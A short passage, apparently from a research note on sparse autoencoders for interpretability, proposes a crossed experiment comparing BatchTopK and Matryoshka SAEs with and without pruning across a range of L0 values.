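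A crossed test on a language model could therefore leave LISTA out at first and compare ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with Matryoshka ones, each with and without pruning. The SAEs should cover a range of L0 values, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. If they are right, the latents of these SAEs already mix correlated features, and pruning would lower L0 further without correcting their directions.
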